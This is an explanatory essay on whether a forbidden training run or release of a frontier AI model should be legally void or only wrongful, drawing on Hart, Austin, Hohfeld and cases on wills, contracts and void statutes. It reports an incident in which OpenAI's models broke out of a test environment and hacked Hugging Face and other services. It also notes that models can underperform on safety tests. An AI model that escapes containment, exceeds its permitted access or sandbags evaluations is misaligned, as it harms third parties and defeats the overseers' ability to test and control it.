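# Legal and contractual limits on training and releasing frontier AI models: should a forbidden release be void or only wrongful?

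## Background: training, release, and the two ways a rule can treat a forbidden act

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. It can write, program, answer questions and carry out long tasks on a computer, and building one from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Governments limit how developers may train and release such models, as do some contracts and some developers' own policies. When a developer breaks one of these limits, the law can either deny the forbidden act any legal effect or accept that the act took effect and hold the developer responsible for it.

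Long before anyone trained an AI model, lawyers decided whether forbidden acts involving wills, sales and road traffic should be void or only wrongful. It helps to know what a model physically is, who has a copy of it, and who can turn it off before considering what either treatment would mean for AI.

### From training to release

A model is a large file of numbers called weights, which set how strongly the parts of a neural network act on one another. Anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model.

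*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey that more than 100 experts helped prepare, describes how developers make the file. They first collect and clean huge amounts of text, images and other data. In pre-training, the model then works through billions or trillions of examples while an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce its mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, which some developers own and others rent. In post-training, developers refine the model with narrower examples and with rewards for good answers, alternating between refining and testing until they are satisfied. Training therefore has no single end point, and anyone drafting a rule against it has to decide which part of the process the rule covers.

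Legal thresholds tend to apply to training. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) points out that the EU AI Act presumes a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and that a US executive order, since revoked, required reports for training above 10^26. Neither threshold counts the computing used to run the model afterwards.

During training, the developer normally holds the only copies of the model, on machines it owns or rents, and can halt the run at any time. The owner of rented machines could halt it too. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in the summer of 2026 and needed no one else's cooperation to do so. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the pause followed a July incident in which OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts models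 for download, and four other services. When OpenAI announced the pause in August, its largest planned runs of reinforcement learning, the reward-based part of post-training, were still on hold.

A developer's own staff usually use a model before outsiders get it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on this stage, calls it internal deployment and predicts that companies will use the most advanced future systems in-house first. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) places it between research and external deployment. The developer still holds every copy and can shut the model down, but the model is doing real work and hardly anyone outside the company can see it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) contrasts this with drug trials, where companies must send protocols and results to the US Food and Drug Administration before and during testing. Governments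 generally don't get comparable information about a model in internal use, and a rule that applies only to release doesn't cover that use.

Release begins when people outside the developer get access. Under hosted access, they send requests to a model that stays on the host's servers, through a chat application or an API, which lets other software send the requests. They receive answers but not the model's weights. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for graded access to AI, lists what a developer who hosts a model can still do: monitor use, limit the rate of requests, cut off a user, investigate abuse, update the safeguards, or discontinue the model. A hosted release is reversible in the sense that the host can end access quickly.

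Ansari stresses, however, that the company that trains a model is often not the company that serves it to users. For example, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offers other companies' models through Amazon Bedrock. To do so, it copies each developer's software into accounts that its own Bedrock team runs. The developer has no access to those accounts, according to AWS's *Data protection*. Both companies then hold the model, so an order that bound only the developer would leave Amazon's copy running unless Amazon also acted on the order.

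Developers can also copy some of a hosted model's abilities through distillation, which means training a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher". The student still works if the teacher is switched off. Bengio and colleagues note that distillation can spread advanced abilities even when the teacher's weights stay private.

With open weights, the developer publishes the model file, and anyone can download it, run it on their own computers, change it and pass it on. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* observes that the host loses all its powers over a downloaded copy. The person who downloaded it can strip out the safeguards or build the model into an autonomous agent without the developer knowing. Sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take down the copies they host. Bengio and colleagues think this is a real barrier to many casual wrongdoers, but a motivated one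 can find the file on another site or may already have it saved. Shutting the model down completely would require everyone who has a copy to switch it off.

Developers can release a model partially, and some widen access in stages. Bengio and colleagues set out seven levels of access, from models that no outsider can use to models that come with their data and code and no restrictions on use. For legal purposes, the important distinction is whether the weights stay on a host's machines or users have their own copy. Theft can give outsiders a copy without any release, although as of December 2025 there was no confirmed public case of it.

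### The will and the speeding fine

In English law, *Wills Act 1837, Section 9* requires a will to be in writing. The person making it must sign it, or acknowledge the signature, in front of at least two witnesses who are present at the same time, and the witnesses must then sign too. If a widow writes that her house should go to her niece, signs the paper alone and puts it in a drawer, she has done nothing wrong and nobody will fine her. But the paper gives the niece nothing, and when the widow dies the house goes wherever it would have gone without it.

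Lawmakers can change what makes an act valid, even after the act has taken place. An order that came into force in September 2020, during the coronavirus pandemic, treated witnesses on a video link as present for wills made since the end of that January. A will signed over a video call in April that had failed the presence requirement at the time could now meet it.

Speeding works differently. A driver who does 90 miles an hour on the motorway gets to a wedding early. If the police catch him, the minimum penalty is a £100 fine and three penalty points, according to the UK government's guidance, *Speeding penalties*. A court can fine him up to £2,500 for speeding on a motorway, and twelve points within three years can bring a driving ban. None of these penalties undoes his early arrival.

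The rule on wills is a validity rule. It sets the conditions for an act to have legal effect, and an act that fails them is void or voidable. The speed limit is a conduct rule, which requires or forbids an act and attaches a penalty or remedy to violation. (The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart built much of his account of law on a difference of this kind.)

Both kinds of rule can apply to the same act. *Introduction to Contract Law*, a textbook chapter from the University of Iowa, gives the example of a promise to commit a crime for money. The agreement is void, so neither side can sue on it, and anyone who commits the crime still faces punishment.

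### One sale, four outcomes

The terms void, voidable, unenforceable and breach are easiest to tell apart when applied to a single contract. Suppose Ruth agrees to sell Dan her car for $3,000. The analysis below draws on both English and American law, which differ in detail.

Suppose first that the car burned in a garage fire last night and Ruth doesn't know it yet. Under the *Sale of Goods Act 1979*, a British statute, the contract is void, meaning it has no legal effect from the start, whether or not anyone objects. Ruth doesn't have to deliver the car, and Dan doesn't have to pay for it. If he has already paid, he can ask for his money back. He can't sue her for breach, because there is no contract to break.

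Now suppose that the car is fine but Ruth is seventeen. In most American states the contract is voidable, meaning that it has legal effect until someone entitled to object, here Ruth, sets it aside. *Introduction to Contract Law* discusses a nearly identical case. Ruth can call off the sale even after Dan has driven the car home. If she does, he returns the car and she returns the cash. Dan does not have this choice. If Ruth does nothing, the sale stands, and if she confirms it once she is an adult, she can no longer back out.

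The right to undo a voidable sale can also be lost. Suppose a swindler uses fraud to get Ruth to sell him the car, then resells it before she cancels the deal. Under the *Sale of Goods Act 1979*, the new buyer keeps the car if he acts in good faith and doesn't know about the fraud. If the swindler had stolen the car instead, the same buyer would ordinarily have to give it up, because a thief has no ownership to pass on.

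Now suppose that Ruth is forty and that she and Dan shook hands but signed nothing. The Uniform Commercial Code is a model statute on commercial dealings that all fifty US states have adopted in some form. Under Vermont's version, in Vermont Statutes Online's *Formal requirements; statute of frauds*, a sale for $500 or more generally needs a record signed by the person resisting the claim. Without one, the contract is unenforceable, though not void. If Ruth changes her mind, a court won't hold her to it. But the contract becomes enforceable if Ruth admits in court that she made it, or once Dan has paid and she has accepted the money.

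Last, suppose both parties are adults, the contract is signed and the car works, but Ruth refuses to hand it over because someone has offered her more. Her refusal is a breach, the violation of a legal or contractual duty. The contract remains effective, so Dan has a claim under it. If a similar car now costs him $3,400, Ruth owes him the extra $400, because the usual aim is to put him where he would have been had she kept her word. Ruth had, in the words of *Introduction to Contract Law*, "the power, though not the right" to refuse. Breach covers statutory duties as well as contractual ones, so the speeding driver is also in breach, though he never agreed to anything.

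Statutes sometimes use these words loosely. *Classes Of Contract As To Validity*, from an old treatise on contracts, criticizes legislators, judges and even textbook writers for writing "void" where the context shows they mean "voidable". An agreement can also be void only in part. Under California's code, for example, a contract that stops someone from working in a lawful trade is void "to that extent", so the rest can remain in force.

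### What can follow a breach

The usual remedies and penalties are these:

- Damages are money that the person in breach pays to whoever suffered the loss.
- An injunction is a court order to do something or, more often, to refrain from doing it.
- A fine is money that the wrongdoer pays to the state as a punishment.
- An order to withdraw a product requires a supplier to stop supplying it, and sometimes to try to get back what customers already have.
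- A criminal penalty follows a conviction and can include prison.

The normal remedy for a broken contract is damages. Courts will order a seller to hand over the promised item mainly when it is unique, as land always is. The parties can also set the damages in advance if the amount is reasonable. *Introduction to Contract Law* gives the example of a $10 million damages clause in the sale of a $100,000 home, which a court would treat as a penalty and refuse to enforce.

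An injunction commands or forbids conduct by a particular person, but it does not by itself cancel the act it forbids. If Dan hears that Ruth is about to sell the car to someone else, a judge may forbid her to do it. If she sells it anyway, she is in contempt of court and the judge can fine or jail her, but the injunction does not by itself make the second sale void. If she has already sold the car, an order not to sell it comes too late, and the judge could at most order her to take some new step.

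Releasing an AI model usually involves contracts, but it differs from making a will or selling a car, and the model can keep running however a court classifies its release. Can a rule on AI training or release make a forbidden act void, voidable or unenforceable, or impose a penalty or remedy for breach? How would each option affect the people who hold copies of the model?

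## What legal theory says about invalidity and punishment

A legislator who wants to stop certain AI releases could declare them void or fine the developers. If invalidity is a kind of penalty, these options differ only in severity. Legal philosophers have long argued about whether it is, mostly using examples of wills, contracts and marriages. They remove part of a rule and look at what remains. This method can establish what kind of thing invalidity is, but not which option would work better against an AI developer, because that depends on how developers, users and courts would behave.

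### Austin's single model of law

The English jurist John Austin, whose main book appeared in 1832, held that every law is a command. In Austin's account, as Paulson (1979) explains in *Rejoinders to Hart on Rules and Rights*, someone gives a command when they intend another person to act or refrain from acting, express that intention, and have the power to impose a sanction for disobedience. The command is a law if it comes from the sovereign or the sovereign's agent and covers a whole class of acts.

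A ban on theft fits the view of law as orders backed by punishment. The rule that a will needs two witnesses doesn't, because nobody orders a widow to make a will or punishes her for signing it alone. In his lectures, Austin briefly suggested a way round this problem by counting nullity as a sanction, alongside public declarations of infamy. On this view, the invalidity of the widow's will is a penalty, like a speeding driver's £100 fine, and fear of it leads her to find witnesses. The comparison is a little awkward because the loss falls on the niece who would have inherited, not the widow. Paulson knew of no legal philosopher who had expressly defended the position, but he thought that writers of quite different schools had tacitly accepted it.

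### Hart's reply

H. L. A. Hart answered Austin in *The Variety of Laws*, the third chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), starting with the different purposes of legal rules. Criminal law requires or forbids conduct regardless of people's wishes. The rules on wills, contracts and marriages give people a way to achieve the legal results they want.

Public officials hold powers of this kind too. At the time, English county courts could hear claims to recover land only if the land's annual value for local taxes was £100 or less. A judge who tried a case over more valuable land committed no offence, but a higher court could quash the order. Hart also gives the example of a vote in a legislature. If a bill passes, the members who voted for it haven't "obeyed" the rule that bills need a majority, nor have those who voted against it broken that rule.

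Hart then argued that nullity is not a punishment. It often doesn't hurt the person it affects, since a seventeen-year-old sued over a contract may be delighted to learn that it doesn't bind her. Hart considered this a minor objection that an ingenious opponent could get around. His more important objection was that a penalty exists to discourage something. Parliament doesn't want people to stop making informal promises to each other; courts just won't enforce them. He thought that calling nullity a punishment was like supposing that the scoring rules of a game exist to eliminate every move except scoring.

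Hart's most important argument concerns what remains of a rule when its legal consequence is removed. If there were no fines or penalty points for speeding, drivers could still understand "no more than 70 miles an hour" and criticise each other for going faster. But if the rule on wills did not make any will invalid, a will with one witness, or none, would work as well as a will with two, and nothing would be left of the requirement. In Hart's words, "The provision for nullity is part of this type of rule itself".

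The same test separates two possible AI laws. "No developer may release this kind of model without approval" is still a clear instruction without a fine, but "A release without approval has no legal effect" does not state a rule without the words "has no legal effect".

The Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen reduced all laws to one type in a different way, by treating each as an instruction to officials to apply a sanction if certain conditions are met. The witness rule then becomes one of many conditions for a judge to act against someone who won't hand over the house. Hart thought this hid what the rules do for the people who use them, much as a baseball rulebook would if it consisted entirely of instructions to umpires. As Kramer points out in *Hart on Legal Powers as Legal Competences*, Hart did not object on logical grounds.

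### Having no permission and having no power

The American jurist Wesley Hohfeld had introduced terms for Hart's distinction in 1913. A legal power, in his sense, is the ability to change legal relations by choosing to do something. *Hohfeld on Rights* gives his table of opposites, which pairs duty with privilege (being free to act) and disability with power.

One of Hohfeld's examples is a landowner who has promised one person not to sell to another. The landowner has a duty not to make that sale, but he still has the power to. If he breaks his word, the buyer gets the land and the landowner answers for the breach. A stranger who signs a deed to the same land is under a disability, meaning he lacks the power to transfer it, so his deed has no effect.

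Hohfeld also warned against confusing a legal power with the physical power to do the acts needed to exercise it. A developer can physically upload a model's weights even if it has a duty not to. It also has the legal power to grant users a licence to the model, and a statute could take that power away. But a disability removes only legal power, so the upload would still work.

### When a defective act takes effect anyway

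In his subtraction argument, Hart assumes that an act is null if it fails a validity rule. He knew that a court order that exceeds the court's jurisdiction is an exception. It stands until a higher court quashes it, because public order would suffer if people could decide for themselves which orders were valid.

Paulson thinks the exception defeats Hart's argument. Hart relied on the idea that nullity necessarily follows when someone fails to meet the conditions, whereas a penalty may or may not follow a crime. But a court order or other official act that fails to meet the conditions may or may not be null. Paulson still accepts that the two kinds of rule differ, but thinks Hart's argument doesn't prove it. A weaker version of the argument seems safe. To count as a validity rule, a rule has to make some defective acts ineffective, either at once or after a challenge.

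Legal challenges matter far more than Hart's example of the will suggests. According to Contreras (2024), in the Oxford doctoral thesis *Validity and Invalidation*, lawyers tend to assume that an act is valid if it meets every condition and otherwise has no legal effect, with nothing in between. But people sign contracts under fraud, judges without a proper appointment issue rulings, and councils make agreements they have no power to make. Ordinary people normally can't treat these acts as void until a court or another authorised body has ruled on them. A challenger needs standing (a recognised right to bring the challenge) and usually has to meet a deadline. Even then, a judge may decline to annul the act, or may annul it only for the future.

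Some legally defective acts stay in force permanently. In 1962 Charles de Gaulle introduced direct elections for the French presidency, and Contreras notes that de Gaulle bypassed the constitution's amendment procedure to do it. The Constitutional Council declared that it had no jurisdiction, and France still elects its presidents directly.

Contreras explains this by saying that legal acts exist because people recognise them. On his account, a community can have strong moral reasons to recognise a defective act, at least for a while, and the remedy should match the seriousness of the injustice. One can doubt that moral theory and still accept his description of what courts do. The description suggests that a law voiding AI releases would not enforce itself. Someone with standing might still have to go to court in time, and until the court ruled, most people would treat the release as valid.

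Kramer also puts recognition at the centre in his criticism of Hart. Hart said that people who accept a rule generally comply with it, criticise others who don't, and admit that criticism of their own lapses is fair. Kramer objects that this describes only rules that impose duties, and doesn't explain what it would mean to accept the rule on wills, which nobody has to use. He suggests that people who accept a rule of that kind can tell when someone has used the power it confers and when an attempt has failed, and that they correct others who get it wrong. The witness rule works because executors, banks and relatives don't treat the widow's unwitnessed paper as a will.

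Kramer finds two more places where Hart forgets his own distinction. Some theorists hold that states have only the obligations they impose on themselves. Hart replied that this can't be right, because there would first have to be a rule that treaties are binding. Kramer says that such a rule only gives states the power to take on obligations and imposes none by itself. And when Hart listed the minimum conditions for a legal system, he required ordinary citizens only to obey, overlooking the legal powers they use when they marry or sign contracts. These lapses are embarrassing for Hart but don't help Austin, because Kramer's complaint in each case is that Hart should have taken powers more seriously.

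### Which treatment restricts people more?

Kramer does agree with Austin that nullity can work as a sanction. Contract law requires the parties to be above a certain age and of sound mind, partly to deter people from exploiting the young and the confused. A lender who knows that a teenager can't be held to a loan has a reason not to offer one. Hart's subtraction argument can survive this because it concerns the rule's structure, not its purpose. The age rule would be empty without nullity, even though nullity also deters. A law that voided AI releases would almost certainly aim to deter them too.

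Stith (2008) argues in *Punishment, Invalidation, and Nonvalidation* that invalidity can control people more tightly than punishment does. He imagines a captain who thinks a private is worn out from daily hikes. The captain could forbid the sergeant to order a hike tomorrow. If the sergeant orders one anyway, the private still has to march, and the sergeant faces punishment afterwards. The captain could instead take away the sergeant's power to order the hike. Then the private can ignore the order, and nobody needs to punish anyone.

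A sergeant threatened with punishment for giving a forbidden order can still choose to give it, just as Adam and Eve could choose to eat the forbidden fruit. Stith writes that invalidation would be like a force field around the tree. It is also cheaper because it doesn't require a prison, but it depends on the private knowing that he may refuse the order.

Stith separates invalidation from what he calls nonvalidation, in which officials take no notice of an act. His example is a couple who want their child in bed by nine. Under nonvalidation, the state declines to back their rule, and the parents lose nothing. If it punishes parents who set a nine o'clock bedtime, defiant parents can still set one, and the child still has to obey. If it declares the bedtime void and tells the child so, it attacks the parents' authority directly. Stith therefore ranks punishment as more restrictive than nonvalidation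 but less restrictive than invalidation.

This distinction helps explain why Hart found nullity so mild. Courts that refuse to enforce an informal promise are not trying to stop people from making or keeping it, so Stith classes the refusal as nonvalidation. When Hart later discussed constitutional limits on legislatures, he was describing invalidation, but he never distinguished it from nonvalidation.

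The ranking depends on the act having no effect without legal recognition, and this condition matters more for AI than the ranking itself. The sergeant's order is only an attempt to create a duty, so once he loses the power to create that duty, there is no order left. Other acts can have effects without legal recognition. People pay gambling debts that no court would enforce, and Stith accepts that when people carry on regardless, invalidation becomes nonvalidation in practice. Similarly, people who have already downloaded a model can keep using it after its release is declared void, so that declaration alone could restrict the developer less than a large fine would. Stith doesn't claim to settle such cases. He is concerned with the independence of groups that make their own rules, and he calls it an empirical question whether invalidation harms that independence more than punishment does.

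### Forbidden but valid, void but innocent

Francisco Suárez, a Spanish Jesuit, had distinguished wrongful acts from invalid ones by 1612. He held that many prohibited acts are valid once someone has done them. A merchant who sells for more than the just price does wrong, but the sale stands. Other acts are invalid without being wrong. Making a will without the required formalities is no sin, but the will creates no legal rights. A marriage between close relatives could be both prohibited and void.

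Suárez thought that people can make promises, gifts and agreements by nature, and that the rules on wills and contracts take some of this power away. Hart thought that these rules give people the power in the first place. Each is partly right, since people made promises before there were courts, but only a legal system can make a promise enforceable in court.

Suárez also considered laws that prescribe how to carry out an act but don't state what happens if someone does it differently. He presumed that a private act done differently was still valid but that an official act was void, because officials get their power from the same authority that prescribed the procedure. Some modern statutes do state the consequence. Where a statute doesn't, Suárez's reasoning implies that a private company's release of a model would be valid even if the company hadn't followed the required procedure.

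Whether an act is valid and whether it is wrongful are separate questions, so there are four possible combinations, shown in the table below. Bigamy belongs in the harshest cell because American law, as Stith notes, both treats the second marriage as void and punishes the person who attempts it. Voidable acts belong in the valid column until someone has them set aside.

| | Valid | Void |
|---|---|---|
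| Permitted | A will signed in front of two witnesses who also sign | A will signed with no witnesses |
| Wrongful | A sale of land to a buyer whom the owner had promised to refuse | A second marriage by someone who is still married |

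## Why an invalid law is a poor model for an invalid release

Courts treat an unconstitutional law as void, but they don't fine the legislators who voted for it. They treat an unwitnessed will in much the same way. Someone designing limits on AI developers might want to copy this approach, because it restrains bodies more powerful than any company without punishing them.

### The case for the comparison

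The best-known American example of an invalid law comes from a dispute over a minor job. The National Archives' *Marbury v. Madison (1803)* recounts that outgoing president John Adams issued William Marbury a commission as a justice of the peace in 1801, but the new secretary of state, James Madison, refused to deliver it. Marbury went directly to the Supreme Court because a 1789 statute seemed to let it hear such cases and order officials to act. Chief Justice John Marshall ruled against him, deciding that Congress had no power to give the Court that role. In the text on HistoryCentral, Marshall wrote that an act of the legislature "repugnant to the Constitution is void".

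The US Supreme Court's *Norton v. Shelby County* (1886) concerned 29 county bonds of $1,000 each. Tennessee's legislature had created a board of commissioners to run Shelby County, which the state constitution didn't allow, and the board had paid for railroad shares with the bonds. The Court held the bonds void, so the investor who owned them couldn't make the county pay. It wrote that "An unconstitutional act is not a law; it confers no rights" (U.S. Reports). *Courts Do Not Nullify Laws*, from an older American treatise on Chest of Books, explains that the court declares there never was a law, rather than cancelling it from the day of the ruling, so nobody ever gained rights or owed duties under it.

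A constitution can also prescribe the steps for passing a law, which Australian lawyers call "manner and form" requirements. From 1929, a statute in New South Wales required a referendum on any bill to abolish the upper house of parliament, and on any bill to repeal the referendum requirement itself. A later government got both kinds of bill through the two houses without a referendum. Opponents sued to stop ministers from presenting the bills to the governor for royal assent, the last step in making a law. They won in Australia's High Court and then before the Privy Council in London, in *Attorney-General for New South Wales v Trethowan* (1932). According to Loveland's *Assessing the Legitimacy of Referendums as a Vehicle for Constitutional Amendment*, the judges relied on section 5 of a British statute, the Colonial Laws Validity Act 1865. They reasoned that certain laws take effect only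 if the legislature passes them in the required manner and form, according to a June 1932 newspaper report in the National Library of New Zealand.

Suppose a statute lets developers train models up to some amount of computing and requires outside approval above that limit. A developer who goes over the limit has exceeded its powers, as Congress did in Marbury's case, or has skipped a compulsory step, as New South Wales did. One could argue that it has therefore legally released nothing. A court then wouldn't have to decide whether the developer meant to break the rule, or how large a fine would need to be to hurt. Companies can budget for fines, but they would find it harder to run a business if no customer had to pay them.

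Judges might well be receptive to the analogy with an invalid law, since courts often extend old rules to new technology. LawAI's *AI is Like…*, a review of 55 analogies for AI, suggests that analogies are more or less suitable for a given purpose rather than right or wrong. An invalid law is not a very suitable analogy if the purpose is to stop people from using a model that its developer had no right to release.

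### Statutes need officials, models need chips

Marshall could completely nullify the 1789 provision because it offered a power to his own court, which declined it. Teaching American History's *Marbury v. Madison* explains that the Court had to interpret the Constitution itself to decide the case. The Shelby County bonds also depended on courts, because a bond is a promise to pay and an investor can't enforce a void one.

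Stopping an invalid bill also depends on officials. In Western Australia, the law required an absolute majority, meaning more than half of all members and not just of those voting, to "amend" the state's electoral boundaries law. The government's bills to repeal and replace that law fell short of that majority. *Attorney General (WA) vs Marquet* (2005) reports that in 2002 the state's Supreme Court held, by four to one, that it would be unlawful for the clerk of parliament to present the bills for assent, because the majority read "amend" as including "repeal". The bills could not become law unless the clerk took them to the governor.

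An AI model needs chips and electricity to run, but unlike a law, it doesn't need officials to apply it. If a judge declares its release void, the model keeps running until the people who operate the servers decide to turn them off.

In both Australian cases, the courts acted before the bills became law. The nearest AI equivalent is an injunction forbidding a developer's staff to upload an unreleased model. Such an injunction could work well, but it wouldn't depend on the release being void.

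Courts can do less to reverse the effects of a forbidden release than those of an invalid law. In a Tennessee case on vLex, officials had collected money under an act that turned out to be void. The claimants couldn't use the act to get the money, but it still belonged to somebody. A court can deal with a fund like that because there is only one and someone is holding it. But returning one copy of a model's weights does nothing about the other copies. A court also can't make engineers forget which data and settings worked in a forbidden training run, and they can use what they learned in the next run, even a lawful one.

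### Knowing on the day whether a release is valid

People need to know whether an act is valid when they are about to rely on it. An executor can count the signatures on a will, and a clerk can find out whether a referendum took place. Whether a statute exceeds the constitution can be much harder to determine. The disputed Shelby County bonds were dated March 1869, and the Supreme Court didn't rule on them until 1886.

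The dangers of a model are often unclear at release. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) warns that the full potential for misuse may not be known until long after a model is first used. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that in OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, engineers noticed some of the agents' unauthorised traffic in May 2026 but didn't understand its significance until an audit in July. If the ability to break out of a test environment had been a ground for invalidity, nobody could have said in May whether a release of those models would be valid.

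This problem is worst for rules that define a forbidden model by what it might eventually do. Some campaigners want to ban artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can match people at most intellectual work, and define it as any AI that could lead to human extinction. In *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*, posted on the forum LessWrong in September 2025, a corporate lawyer argues that a ban defined by outcome can't apply until the harm has happened, and that extinction would leave nobody to enforce it.

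The law acts on risks, including one described as "could lead to extinction", just as police stop a dangerous driver who hasn't hit anyone. But people can recognise dangerous driving, while experts disagree about which models could cause a catastrophe. If the release of such a model were void, a cloud company would have to settle that disagreement to find out whether it had a contract.

The blogger TsviBT asked in *What could a policy banning AGI look like?* (2024) whether a vague definition is a problem, given that the law already uses many. The lawyer replies that society survives when a court confuses murder with manslaughter but might not survive a mistake about AGI. She also expects companies to exploit any vagueness, as multinationals do when they avoid tax without quite breaking the law. Precision matters even more if a forbidden release is void, because every customer then has to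 guess whether a vague rule invalidates the release they use. If the release is only wrongful, a judge can apply the rule after hearing the evidence, and only the accused has to wait for the answer.

Her solution is to ban specific warning signs, as nuclear agreements do. She cites 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, and missiles that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. These numbers are clear, though not all of them are bans. Inspectors use the plutonium and uranium quantities to decide how closely to watch the material, and the missile figures come from export guidelines. For AI, she suggests warning signs such as a system's ability to copy itself without help, acquire resources on a large scale, or deceive systematically.

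Establishing whether a model has any of those abilities would take a test, and a model can underperform on a test. Petrie and colleagues say that making tests reliable is a very difficult open problem when a developer may have trained the model to do badly on them. The amount of computing used in training is easier to measure, but the lawyer considers it a crude substitute that companies would find ways around. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists several: a developer can stay under the limit and then improve the model by fine-tuning, copy abilities from a larger model, or shift computing from training to use. Ansari adds that the EU, the US and the UK have all relied on developers' own figures.

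Legislators therefore face a difficult choice, because the test that best suits a validity rule, a number that people can look up on the day, is only loosely related to danger. LawAI's *What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?* uses the term "governance misspecification" for the general problem that a rule based on a proxy can miss its purpose. One reply to the lawyer, in *Most “AGI ban” proposals define AGI by outcome*, is that campaigners don't have to supply the definition. Americans talked about an assault weapons ban, while its text set a limit of ten rounds for ammunition magazines. That is a fair point about campaigners, but someone still has to find a similarly clear limit for AI.

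### What void laws leave behind

Even *Norton* (U.S. Reports) allows an exception for a "de facto" officer, someone who occupies a lawful office without a proper right to it. Courts often treat such an officer's acts as binding for reasons of public policy. The Shelby County commissioners didn't qualify because their office had never lawfully existed. A North Carolina opinion on Case.law goes further in protecting people who rely on a void statute. Until a competent authority declares it unconstitutional, they may presume it is valid, and their highest duty is to obey it.

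In 1940 the US Supreme Court retreated from the idea that a void statute has no effects. A drainage district in Arkansas had used a federal statute to reduce its debts in court. The Court then held the statute unconstitutional in another case, and bondholders sued for the original amount and lost. The Court held that the earlier judgment stood, and that a statute, before anyone declares it invalid, can have consequences that judges can't fairly ignore.

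Courts sometimes keep void laws in force. In 1985 the Supreme Court of Canada found that Manitoba had passed its statutes only in English for most of a century, although the constitution required French as well. This made almost all the province's laws invalid, but the court treated them as temporarily valid while the legislature translated and re-enacted them, because otherwise Manitoba would have had hardly any law.

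A widely used AI model could put a judge in a similar position. If hospitals and businesses had built their systems on it before the challenge reached court, the judge might delay the declaration for some months to let them switch, and the forbidden model would run with the court's permission until then.

### One model, three kinds of release

Suppose a statute requires approval for any training run above 10^26 operations, and exceeding the approved amount voids both the approval and any release of the model. A developer, Alder, gets approval for a run of 10^27 operations and secretly uses three times as many. Alder therefore loses the defence that approved developers have against certain lawsuits.

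Alder could release the model in three ways. It could sell hosted access to two million subscribers at $20 a month. It could sell a private copy to one cloud company, Brook, for $300 million, half now and half in a year. Or it could publish the weights for free.

| Release | What "void" removes | What keeps working |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | Subscribers' contracts; Alder's claim to unpaid fees; its approval and legal defence | Alder's servers, and access for everyone Alder continues to serve |
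| Private copy | The contract with Brook, including Brook's duty to pay the second $150 million; Alder's approval and legal defence | Brook's copy, on Brook's machines |
| Open weights | The model licence, including its restrictions on users; Alder's approval and legal defence | Every downloaded copy |

Alder takes in $40 million a month from hosted access, and losing the right to sue for that money may not matter much, because subscribers pay by card in advance and Alder can cut off anyone whose payment fails. The arrangement can continue as long as both sides want it to, as it does with gamblers who honour their debts. The income would be less secure, since some subscribers might claim refunds and large customers on annual contracts might leave. But a regulator who wants the model offline immediately should order Alder to turn it off.

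Voiding the contract with Brook would put more financial pressure on Alder, which is still waiting for $150 million. But voiding the whole contract would also cancel Brook's promises about the weights, which probably include guarding them, keeping them away from other companies and deleting them when the deal ends. Alder might still be able to protect the model as a trade secret, and a regulator might have the power to order its deletion, but Alder would lose the simplest way to get the copy back. A better statute would void only Brook's duty to pay and leave its promises about the weights in place, much as California's code voids some contracts only "to that extent".

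Alder charges nothing for open weights, so it loses no payments if the release is void. It does lose the model licence, which might forbid users to build weapons or run scams with the model. A careful company might stop using the model because it no longer has clear permission, but a scammer wouldn't. Alder could in theory object to unlicensed use, but it has little reason to sue because it gave the model away.

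Open weights are the hardest of the three releases to reverse, and they are the release for which Alder depends least on contracts that a court could void. If invalidity were the only consequence of a forbidden release, a developer who expected legal trouble would have a reason to publish the weights.

### Where the comparison does hold

Alder's approval is a much better match for an invalid statute because it exists only in law, unlike a model that people can download. Once the approval is void, any regulator, insurer or customer who has to check for it can treat Alder as having none. A separate conduct rule could then impose a fine on Alder for operating without approval or require it to withdraw the model.

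The government can also make the mistake, as when an official grants an approval that the agency had no power to give. *Norton* suggests how to think about such approvals, though it concerned a county board. If the legislature never lawfully created the agency, its approvals resemble the commissioners' bonds, which were void. If the agency is lawful and only the official's appointment was defective, a court might well uphold what the official signed.

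Developers who told the truth deserve some protection. If a court declared their approval void from the start, a release they had believed lawful could turn out to be an offence. The North Carolina reasoning about people who obey a void statute would support protecting them. Alder could not rely on that reasoning because it lied about its computing, but Brook might be able to if it had checked Alder's approval before it bought the model.

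### Chips that need permission

Some engineers propose designing the chips that train models to require permission. This is the closest technical equivalent to invalidity, because a training run without permission would fail.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes a design for future chips that would each contain thousands of tiny security circuits. Each circuit would control something the chip can't do without, such as part of its addition or the routing of data. The circuit keeps an allowance, which is zero when the chip powers on. To raise it, the circuit generates a new random number and sends it, probably through the chip's owner, to whoever grants permission, such as a regulator. The regulator signs a permission for that number with a secret key. If the circuit finds that the signature is genuine, it adds to the allowance. Each operation uses one unit, and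 when none are left, the circuit stops its part of the chip.

The random number is new each time, so the owner can't reuse an old permission. Each circuit needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would take up only about 0.5 per cent of an Nvidia H100, an AI chip with 80 billion transistors.

Petrie explains that the regulator couldn't just send an "off" signal, because the owner could disconnect the chips from the internet and shield them from any transmission. The chips therefore have to stop working unless they keep receiving permission. In this way they resemble the rule on wills, which nobody has to police.

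These circuits count operations regardless of their purpose. Petrie and colleagues propose a more selective control, a second processor that sits next to the AI chip in a tamper-proof case and monitors everything going in and out. It could require permission only for very large training runs, and the permission could expire, so a regulator could stop a developer by not renewing it. They point out that such rules prevent violations directly, whereas ordinary enforcement has to find and punish violators.

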